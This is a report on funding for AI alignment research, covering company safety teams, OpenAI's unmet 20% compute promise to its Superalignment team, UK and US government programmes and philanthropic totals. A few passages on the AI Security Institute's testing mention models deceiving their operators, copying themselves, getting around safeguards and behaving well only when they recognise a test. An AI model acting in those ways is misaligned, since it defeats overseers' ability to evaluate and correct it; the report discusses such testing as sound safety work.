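The number of people matters more. At $600,000 each, a team of five at OpenAI would cost $3m a year and a team of 20 would cost $12m. OpenAI's main alignment team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, which implies $15m a year. This later headcount is above the assumed range, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. At Anthropic, the choice of which employees to count could change the result even more. Counting all 164 would give about $98m, three times the estimate for the four companies combined.

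The estimate also assumes that companies spend about as much on computing for each researcher as charities do. The author thought companies probably spend more, which would make the total too low. A charity has to rent processors or ask a donor for them, while a researcher at a large AI company may be able to experiment on its most advanced models.

No better estimate seems to have replaced the 2023 figure. One tally of expected funding for 2024 listed $30m for AI companies, which looks like the old estimate rounded down. Another tally for the same year excluded their internal spending. The companies were growing quickly, so a figure based on their size in 2023 is probably well below what they spent in 2025, but it is impossible to say how far below without new headcounts.

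### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a very large amount of computing power. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them.

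OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (its computing capacity) to this problem over the following four years. The *New Yorker* later said this share could be worth more than $1bn. If so, it would have come to at least $250m a year, about eight times the estimate for all four companies, and been the largest contribution anyone had made to alignment research. Leike said publicly that a fifth of the company's compute was "not a small amount".

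*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a member or associate of the team who said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the amount. The source suggested several ways to read the promise, which the table applies to a simplified case in which OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
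|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Little at first, most at the end | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

The most generous of these readings of OpenAI's promise would give the team four times as much computing as the others. All of them are based on the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more processors. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and doubled that every year, it would have 800 in the fourth, and even 20 units would be only 2.5% of that. Some readers instead took the promise to mean a fifth of all the computing that OpenAI then expected to have over the four years.

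### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%, however the promise was interpreted. Its computing came from the ordinary quarterly budget. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors, even though it was far below the promised amount. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

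In 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported that the team had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest processors. Team members believed that the company was keeping the better ones for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

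Most of these sources are anonymous. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their OpenAI shares, because the company threatened in its exit agreements to take back the shares of anyone who criticised it. The two reports may also rely on some of the same people. But the evidence that the team got far less computing than it expected is strong, because the accounts agree on this and Leike complained openly about a shortage when he resigned. The figure of 1% to 2% is less certain, since OpenAI has not published its own figure.

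Providing 1% to 2% in the first year was compatible with the loosest reading of the promise, under which most of the computing would come in the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the computing to the problem and expected many teams besides Superalignment to work on it, so their use could count too. Neither argument fits well with Murati's reported remark. If she believed the commitment had never been realistic, the company was probably not saving the computing for later.

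Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. But another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

Even the small share of computing may have been expensive. If 20% was worth $1bn over four years, then 1% to 2% was worth $50m to $100m, or roughly $12m to $25m a year, about as much as the team's 25 members would have cost. This calculation is crude, because the two percentages may refer to different totals and old processors are worth less than new ones. But it suggests that an estimate based mainly on salaries can miss substantial spending. Adding this computing to the team's $15m would bring OpenAI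 alone close to the $32m estimated for all four companies.

### The end of the team

In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale test of whether people could supervise systems smarter than themselves. According to Kahn's source, the shortage of computing power prevented more ambitious work.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, less than a year into its four-year programme, and told the remaining members they would move to other parts of the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the work into its wider research. It became harder for outsiders to see how many people at OpenAI were doing alignment research, though the research did not necessarily stop.

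OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing. Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models became more powerful. They favoured rigorous testing of the models then in development over theories about how to control future ones. That strategy is defensible, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced the previous July.

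More researchers left OpenAI over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike went to Anthropic, which could fund him to continue his work. OpenAI would therefore have lost more safety staff than the field as a whole did. Altman later told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew. He said OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones.

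Leike also told the *New Yorker* that the Superalignment team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If the promise of computing power persuaded researchers to stay, OpenAI benefited without having to deliver it. The announcement is not a usable measure of alignment spending. Counting it as $1bn for 2023 would add many times the total of all grants in the field that year.

### Grants to outside researchers

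Companies have also funded researchers they do not employ. These programmes are much smaller than the 20% promise, but some of their awards are public.

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10m AI safety fund. The fund was mainly for developing better ways to evaluate models and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such tests are useful both to the public and to companies preparing to release a product.

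OpenAI announced another $10m that December for a grant programme called Superalignment Fast Grants. University groups, graduate students, charities and independent researchers could apply. The main subjects were interpretability, scalable oversight and the supervision of strong models by weaker ones, which the Superalignment team was also studying. The programme was larger than the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition and much closer to alignment research in the strict sense.

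OpenAI seems to have kept this promise. An outside tally of 2024 grants lists $9.9m for the programme, almost the full amount. Its estimate for the Frontier Model Forum's fund is only $3m, so most of that fund's $10m was probably still to come. Both figures appear to count money awarded rather than paid out, so recipients may have received some of it later.

Together these grants came to about $13m in 2024, roughly 40% of what the four companies were thought to spend on their own safety teams the year before. OpenAI's $10m was about 1% of the possible value of the computing it had promised in July 2023. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team five months after announcing the grants, so many recipients probably did most of their work after the team working on the same topics was gone.

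## What have governments paid for since 2023?

The British government promised more than $100m for a taskforce on advanced AI before AI companies announced their $10m grant programmes in late 2023. Public money on that scale was new to the subject, and most of it has gone to a body that tests AI models. The UK's Alignment Project, launched in 2025, is the main government-led programme set up specifically to fund alignment research, and companies and foundations provide part of its money.

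### Public money before 2023

Governments had been paying for AI research for decades. PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023) covers British spending on AI of every kind. Research councils rarely named alignment as a subject, probably because they divide their budgets among established disciplines. A computer scientist could present related work as software verification or robotics, which reviewers already knew how to judge. Even the Oxford institute's grant from the European Research Council was for studying decisions under uncertainty.

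British funders more often used the words "responsible" or "trustworthy". In 2022 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs the country's research councils, announced £117m for centres that train doctoral students in AI. The priorities included trustworthy AI, health, farming and defence. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2024), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, put UKRI's allocation to AI research at over £1bn and named two programmes on responsible AI. The government had elsewhere listed both programmes as work on AI's effects on society.

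It is therefore hard to say how much alignment research these budgets supported. One outside estimate put academic funding for AI safety at about $1m a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64m. The low figure covers only academics connected to effective altruism, while the high one includes other researchers, many of whom worked on related problems such as making systems robust. The $1m estimate is near the bottom of the range because most of the academic groups known for AI safety already relied on money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders.

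### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that include machine learning. It planned to spend $10m in each of two financial years, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5m to regrant through the programme, so a quarter of the planned $20m was private money.

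In each round, NSF could fund up to five smaller projects, with as much as $800,000 each over three years, and up to four larger ones, with as much as $1.5m each over four years. These limits add up to $10m a round. To limit conflicts of interest, NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal.

Parts of the call were close to alignment research. NSF wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is roughly what alignment researchers worry about. It also invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models, because tests that look only at a system's answers might miss some unexpected behaviour.

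Other conditions favoured engineers who work on machines with a well-defined job. Applicants had to choose a system, define what safety meant for the whole system, state their assumptions about its surroundings and show how they would check that it was safe. Larger projects also had to experiment on a real system. These conditions are easier to meet for a self-driving car, which must not hit anything, than for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. NSF excluded work on defending systems against attackers and work that made systems safer only by making them more accurate.

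NSF later announced $10.9m for 11 projects, most of which followed this engineering approach. Researchers at the University of Virginia would stress-test software for autonomous vehicles with rare but realistic scenarios. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would work mainly on power systems. Princeton researchers would build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to act unsafely. Several other groups studied reinforcement learning or the control of autonomous machines in unfamiliar conditions.

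Two projects dealt directly with systems that generate text or other content. Harvard researchers planned to develop mathematical assurances that such systems would not stray from their intended behaviour in the near or long term. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois planned to develop algorithms to check the systems' output, with alignment to human values as one aim. NSF's announcement did not give the size of each award, but the average was just under $1m, so the two projects together may have received about $2m.

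NSF's average award was about five times that of the 2015 competition, but its programme had the same weakness. Many of the winners were continuing established work on safe control, so the money may have done more to expand that field than to bring people into alignment.

The US counterpart to the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It works mainly on testing and standards. In July 2025 the White House called for funding similar to the British alignment fund, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A year later NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, were preparing a programme called AI Forge. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, expected it to give universities grants of $750,000 to $3m for subjects including interpretability and control.

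### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, the British government announced £100m for its taskforce. At the AI Safety Summit that November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) claimed that the £100m was more than any other country was providing for AI safety.

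The taskforce had also been looking for ways to use AI in public services and strengthen British AI capabilities. DSIT kept that work in the department when it created the institute, so the £100m was not only for safety.

DSIT promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, gives its budget as £66m per financial year. If it also received £66m for 2024–25, and the £100m included that year, about £34m was left for the taskforce's first year. Adding the £100m to £66m for every year since the first would then overstate what the government had promised, because it would count 2024–25 twice.

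The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240m of the £2bn for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2bn was for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the £240m covers the same period, it comes to £60m a year, slightly less than before even without allowing for inflation. That is still a larger and steadier income than any alignment charity in this history could count on.

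Budgets are easier to find than spending figures. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, which sets out changes to the department's budget for Parliament to approve, puts AI under the same heading as broadband, the communications regulator and the data protection regulator. That heading had a budget of about £347m, more than five times the institute's yearly funding, so it can't be used to work out what the institute spent.

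Some of the government's spending on "AI safety" was not for research. The two-day summit in November 2023 cost DSIT £27.7m, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is slightly more than the Alignment Project had raised by early 2026.

### What the institute does

DSIT originally gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and academics.

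- The first was whether a model could help criminals or terrorists, for instance with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.
- The second was harm to society, such as biased answers or damage to people's trust in institutions.
- The third was whether people could get around a model's safeguards.
- The fourth was loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

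By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). It is not a regulator, and its tests do not certify that a model is safe. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI systems that outside researchers can use and extend.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His examples were all things that people might do with AI, and did not include a system that escapes its makers' control.

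Kyle also promised that the institute's work would not change. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* interpreted the new name as narrower because "safety" had also covered misinformation and the social effects of AI. The institute's later activities are mostly consistent with Kyle's promise. Its research areas still include alignment, control and AI's influence on people, and it launched its alignment fund less than six months after the name change.

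### Grants from the institute

The institute's first grants went to research on other subjects. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported in May 2024 that the government would provide up to £8.5m for research on how to protect society from the risks of AI. These Systemic Safety Grants were worth up to £200,000 each. The institute expected the first £4m to support about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

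A second programme, the £5m Challenge Fund of March 2025, also offered up to £200,000 per project. The UK government said the fund's subjects included preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The institute was also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which had £8.22m of initial government money to improve the country's cyber resilience, according to Sims. A tally of "AI safety" grants could easily include all three, although none was mainly for alignment.

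The Alignment Project was a clear change in government funding. The UK government announced it on 30 July 2025, with more than £15m in funding, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers in any discipline could apply for up to £1m. Amazon's cloud computing business offered up to £5m in computing credits, and private investors would look for companies with commercial ideas about alignment.

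The first partners included Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, UKRI, the research agency ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund joined later. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, and the total reached £27m, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026.

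It is unclear how much of the £27m came from taxpayers, because the announcements specified only OpenAI's contribution. It is also unclear whether the total includes Amazon's credits, which researchers can spend only on Amazon's computers. The total may also overlap with the giving of partners such as Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The institute described the £27m as the funding available, while The Alignment Project says it was awarded in the first round. If the full amount was awarded, the average grant was around £450,000.

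The winners came from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study, among other questions, how people might control an AI system by deciding what it remembers and forgets. Economists have had little reason to study this kind of control because people cannot be made to forget on command.

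At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Many different models can fit the same training data, and researchers cannot easily predict which one training will produce. The Stanford team's procedure arrives at models according to a known probability distribution, and the team wants to find out whether this makes it possible to steer training towards aligned models.

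LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Developers train the checker to pursue goals as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, so his seat did not necessarily give him a say in the award. The companies' role has attracted more criticism. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* raised questions about independence because of the heavy reliance on corporate partners. A company that helps pay for alignment research may prefer projects that its own engineers can use. But researchers need access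 to advanced models and large amounts of computing power, which few institutions outside the companies can provide.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency that funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. It gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59m, more than twice the later total for the Alignment Project.

ARIA (2025) described the original plan as combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. To balance an electricity grid, for example, researchers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overload. An AI system would then propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that, if the model was accurate, its proposal would respect those limits. ARIA called the AI that would enforce such guarantees a "gatekeeper".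 Operators could rely on the proof without understanding how the system had reached its proposal.

The guarantee depends on the model of the world, so a valid proof offers no protection against a type of grid failure that the model leaves out. Karnofsky made a similar objection to the Singularity Institute's plans in 2012. The objection is less serious for a power grid, whose behaviour engineers can measure, than for a system that acts freely in the world.

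ARIA divided the work into theory and tools, machine learning, and applications. In its first call for theory, in April 2024, ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The largest award, £18m, was to go to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for that award.

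ARIA then cancelled the £18m award. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explained that general AI models had improved faster than it expected. It no longer thought it worthwhile to build specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools, and decided instead to expand the tools so that future AI systems could work with them. It had also assumed that companies might not release the most dangerous models openly, but concluded that this was wrong.

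ARIA's programme now concentrates on using AI to write software with machine-checked proofs of its security. Earlier application projects continued to their planned end, including one whose members had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA has since been inviting teams to build provably secure software, which other specialists then try to break.

The change makes the £59m hard to classify. Developing guarantees that an AI system will stay within limits set by people is alignment research by any reasonable definition. Software without security flaws could help contain a dangerous system, but it would be valuable even if nobody worried about AI's goals. Counting the full amount as alignment funding was defensible in 2024 but is much less so now.

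### How much was for alignment?

The table lists the main programmes for which an official source gives a sum.

| Body and programme | Year | Promised | Awarded or paid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy | $10.9m awarded | Safety of systems that learn |
| UK taskforce | 2023 | £100m | Not published separately | Testing, safety research and other AI policy |
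| UK AI Security Institute | 2025–26 | £66m | Not published separately | Testing and safety research |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59m | Not published separately | Mathematical guarantees, later secure software |
| UK, Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | £8.5m | £4m offered in the first phase | Protecting society from AI risks |
| UK, Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5m | Not published separately | Misuse and critical systems |
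| UK, Alignment Project | 2025 | £15m, later £27m with partners | £27m awarded, by its own account | Alignment |

NSF's $20m was worth about £15m at the July 2025 exchange rate. The promises add up to about £280m if the Alignment Project is counted at £27m and the £100m lasted until March 2025. Some money may be counted twice, because the institute could have paid for its grants out of its yearly budget.

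A strict count of alignment research would include the Alignment Project and the two NSF projects on generative AI, which come to about £28.5m, or a tenth of the total. A generous count would add the rest of NSF's programme and all of ARIA's, for a sum of £101m, or 36%, though this includes an £18m award that ARIA cancelled.

Neither count includes alignment research by the institute's own staff. The institute lists alignment as one of seven examples of its research areas. If alignment received a seventh of the taskforce's and institute's budgets, the strict count would rise to nearly a fifth of the total. Nothing suggests that the institute divides its money equally, so this calculation shows only how much the missing figure could matter. A share between a tenth and a fifth seems more reasonable than the generous count's 36%. The share paid for by taxpayers must be lower, because the Alignment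 Project includes at least £5.6m of private money.

### Does testing support alignment research?

The main argument for counting publicly funded testing as alignment research is that researchers cannot improve alignment unless they can tell whether a method has worked. The survey *AI Alignment* includes evaluation in the field for this reason. For example, a laboratory might train a model to be honest and get honest answers to every question its developers thought to ask, but an outside team that specialises in detecting deception could find cases they missed.

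Government testers have some advantages over academics and charities because they can examine models before release, don't depend on selling them, and, if they have security clearance, can test for dangers that involve classified information. The institute's free Inspect software saves other researchers from building their own testing tools. The institute has also studied how to test models, including the problem that evaluators may underestimate what a model can do.

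The case against is that a test can reveal a fault, such as a model deceiving its operators in 5% of trials, without suggesting how to train a model that never does so. DSIT accepted much of this in 2023, when it wrote that evaluations "alone are not sufficient" and might have fundamental limits. For instance, a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

Much of the testing also measures how much damage a model could do by obeying a user who wants help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. A model that helps a user attack a hospital's computers, as asked, is aligned with that user's intentions. These tests therefore reveal little about whether a system has goals of its own that conflict with people's, though they matter for public safety and may persuade companies to add safeguards.

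Public testing could draw effort away from alignment. The institute's technical staff include people from leading AI laboratories and nonprofits, some of whom might otherwise have worked on training methods. Companies might also leave some of their own testing to the government, though they could equally use the time saved to do more alignment research. Neither effect is easy to measure.

The argument for counting testing as alignment research is therefore much stronger for tests of loss of control than for tests of misuse, and the institute does not publish how it divides its budget between them. In July 2025, after the institute had been testing models for nearly two years, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, still called alignment "urgent and under-resourced". He was launching a fund and had an obvious reason to stress the need for it. But testing had given the institute the staff and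 contacts to run that fund, which may turn out to be testing's most useful contribution to alignment research.

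## How much was spent in total, and by how few funders?

Nobody publishes a yearly total for the whole field. Most available estimates come from Farquhar, who estimated what organisations spent on AI safety from 2014 to 2016 and forecast 2017, and Stephen McAleese, who added up the main funds' grants from 2014 to 2024. Their figures show growth from under $2m a year to more than $100m. By most estimates, one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supplied more than half of the money in the later years.

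### Farquhar's estimates for 2014–2017

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the AI safety share from its list of projects.

| Kind of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at charities | $0.95m | $1.65m | $1.84m | $2.08m |
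| Technical research in companies | $0 | $0.70m | $1.60m | $2.10m |
| Technical research at universities | $0 | $0 | $1.22m | $1.48m |
| Strategy | $0.80m | $0.93m | $1.50m | $2.14m |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | $0 | $0 | $0.40m | $1.26m |
| Total | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m | $9.09m |

The charity entries are the most reliable. Farquhar put MIRI's main budget at $0.95m, $1.65m and $1.75m for the first three years, and MIRI's tax returns show almost identical expenses. The company entries are much less reliable. His $450,000 for OpenAI in 2016 seems to assume one full-time and one half-time safety researcher, at a full-time rate of $300,000 a year. Companies made up about a quarter of the 2016 total, so a few wrong guesses about individual employees could change that total noticeably.

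Farquhar also gave a higher forecast of $10.5m for 2017. Most of the difference is a guess of $1m for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he left out of the table.

His estimates show who spent the money, not who gave it, but some of it can easily be traced to donors. In 2016, before Open Philanthropy dominated the field, about a third of the total came from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which Elon Musk had mostly paid for.

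### McAleese's count of grants

McAleese wrote *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* mainly to help people find funding. He picked out the AI safety grants from the public databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. He counted work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. An "other" category included some large gifts from individuals.

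McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's payments to the Long-Term Future Fund from its total to avoid double counting. He described no similar correction for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, so a little double counting may remain.

McAleese presented the yearly totals as a chart. For 2014 to 2022, the table uses figures that a reader copied from an early version of the spreadsheet behind the chart. The 2023 figure is the sum of McAleese's estimates for the three main funds, and the 2024 figure is his full count, which he added in January 2025.

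| Year | Farquhar: money spent | McAleese: grants made |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $0 |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $1.2m |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $6.6m |
| 2017 | $9.09m (forecast) | $43.2m |
| 2018 | | $4.3m |
| 2019 | | $63.8m |
| 2020 | | $19.6m |
| 2021 | | $90.8m |
| 2022 | | $118.7m |
| 2023 | | $80.3m (three funds) |
| 2024 | | $111.2m |

The copied figures don't show which funders they include. The 2015 entry is $1,186,000, exactly the amount Open Philanthropy added to the Future of Life Institute's competition, so the series seems to begin with Open Philanthropy alone. The later entries probably include other funders, because the entries up to 2022 add up to $348m, more than the $336m total McAleese later gave for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants.

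The two estimates for 2016 are almost the same by coincidence. More than four fifths of McAleese's figure is Open Philanthropy's grant of about $5.5m to start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Farquhar thought the centre had spent only $50,000 of it by the end of the year. The rest of his total was mostly spending by MIRI, the Oxford institute, companies and the winners of the 2015 competition, and McAleese's figure leaves out nearly all of that spending.

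### Why the totals jump

A rise from nothing in 2014 to $111.2m in 2024 averages $11.1m a year. McAleese gave the average yearly increase as about $13m, the same figure as in an earlier version of his post, so he may not have recalculated it after adding 2024.

Neither average describes a typical year. Grants rose by $37m in 2017, fell by $39m in 2018 and rose by $60m in 2019. These swings are mainly due to multi-year grants. Open Philanthropy's three-year grants to OpenAI and MIRI, worth $33.75m together, are counted in full in 2017 and make up 78% of that year's total. Spreading them evenly over the three years gives totals of $20.7m for 2017 and $15.5m for 2018, a fall of a quarter instead of nine tenths.

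McAleese also calculated a moving average to smooth out the swings between years. Each year's value was 40% of that year's grants plus 60% of the previous year's average. This changes the 2017 figure from $43.2m to about $19m, and the 2018 figure from $4.3m to about $13m. The moving average is easier to read, but it lags behind actual growth. For 2022 it is about $79m, a third less than the grants made that year.

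Cryptocurrency donations caused another jump in funding. McAleese's chart includes the anonymous gift of $15.6m to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute's $25m programme of grants and fellowships, both in 2021, but not the rest of Vitalik Buterin's gift to the institute. The institute has been slow to spend that money on grants. One reader expected it to give $30m for AI safety in 2024, but McAleese estimated $5m for that year.

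### The largest funder's share

McAleese's count for 2024 includes $63.6m from Open Philanthropy, $13.2m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4m from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gave 79% of the total from these three. The count also includes $10m from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9m from OpenAI's grant programme and smaller sums from four other sources. Open Philanthropy's share of the full count is 57%.

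The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives 2025 figures for eight active funders, which total $554m. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400m (72%) of that, and Longview Philanthropy is second with $60m (11%).

The last column of the table below gives a standard measure of concentration, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. If two funders each gave half the money, the score would be 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. A score of 1.5 means funding is more concentrated than that, however many small funders there are.

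| Funders counted | Total | Largest funder's share | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, three main funds | $80.3m | 57% | 2.1 |
| 2024, three main funds | $80.8m | 79% | 1.5 |
| 2024, McAleese's full count | $111.2m | 57% | 2.8 |
| 2025, the bulletin's eight funders | $554m | 72% | 1.8 |

Open Philanthropy's share of the three funds' total appears to rise from 57% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, at least partly because the 2024 data are incomplete. McAleese's 2024 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is based on $19.9m of grants for all causes, which matches the fund's main round. It leaves out $20.7m from the fund's Initiative Committee and its special round on AI chips. If all of that $20.7m was for AI safety, Open Philanthropy's share was 63%.

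But McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy is also too low. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168m in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field and training them). That is more than two and a half times what McAleese found in its public database. With this figure and the higher one for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest funder's share is 82%.

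The database is missing late and unpublished grants. It also generally left out grants that Open Philanthropy advised other donors to make, according to the chief executive's annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025). Those donors provided about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all causes in 2024.

Counting grants by their heading in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* can also miss AI safety funding. The database lists a $25.6m grant in June 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Anyone who counted only the grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would miss it. The grant equals 40% of the total McAleese found from Open Philanthropy for 2024.

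Another estimate suggests that funding was much less concentrated. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic funding for climate at $9bn to $15bn in 2023, about 20 times the amount for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450m to $750m for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient Giving's $168m would be 22% to 37%. The ratio is approximate, and Coefficient Giving published no breakdown. But its staff advised more than 20 individual donors, so they probably knew of gifts that appear in no public database. They were also arguing that the field needed more money, so they had no reason to exaggerate how much it already had.

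Even so, the same article described Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. A guess from late 2024 agrees with the higher estimates. The forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in…* listed kinds of work that Open Philanthropy would not or could not support, such as political campaigns and most research on agent foundations. Its author thought many groups doing such work had access to only about 25% of the available philanthropic money.

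These shares describe who chooses the grants, but the money may come from more people. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200m from donors other than Good Ventures, about a fifth of its total for all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter does not give the amount that went to AI. Grouping the money by donor instead could also make the field look more concentrated, because Good Ventures' money also reached some smaller funds.

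Concentrated funding can limit how much a charity raises, even when its largest funder would give more. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. If a charity sets the limit at half, it can accept another dollar from Good Ventures only after someone else gives a dollar. Coefficient Giving described this as an implicit matching donation.

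### Why funding did not rise sevenfold in 2025

The three main funds' total for 2024 was $80.8m, and the bulletin's total for 2025 was $554m, almost seven times as much. Most of the apparent growth comes from changes in what was counted.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two totals as published | $80.8m | $554m | 6.9 times |
| The same three funders in both years | $80.8m | $438m | 5.4 times |
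| The same three funders, counted more consistently | $214m | $388m | 1.8 times |

The bulletin includes Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and three other funders that are missing from the 2024 sum. Without them, the bulletin's total is $438m. The two sums still differ in scope, because the bulletin counts all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, while McAleese counted only AI grants from the fund's main round.

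For the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, the last row uses totals for all causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total fell from $40.6m to $34.3m, and the Long-Term Future Fund's fell from $5.4m to about $3m. The $3m figure is a guess because the fund had posted no grant updates since early 2024. For Coefficient Giving, the row uses the organisation's own totals, which roughly doubled from $168m to $351m. The field's total also roughly doubled if other funders' giving changed little.

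Funding closer to alignment research grew faster. Coefficient Giving reported that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46m to $157m. Berger had earlier put the 2024 figure at roughly $50m, but the total more than tripled by either estimate. These figures are the best for comparing the two years because they come from the same organisation, although no outsider has checked them. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1bn to the wider category in 2026.

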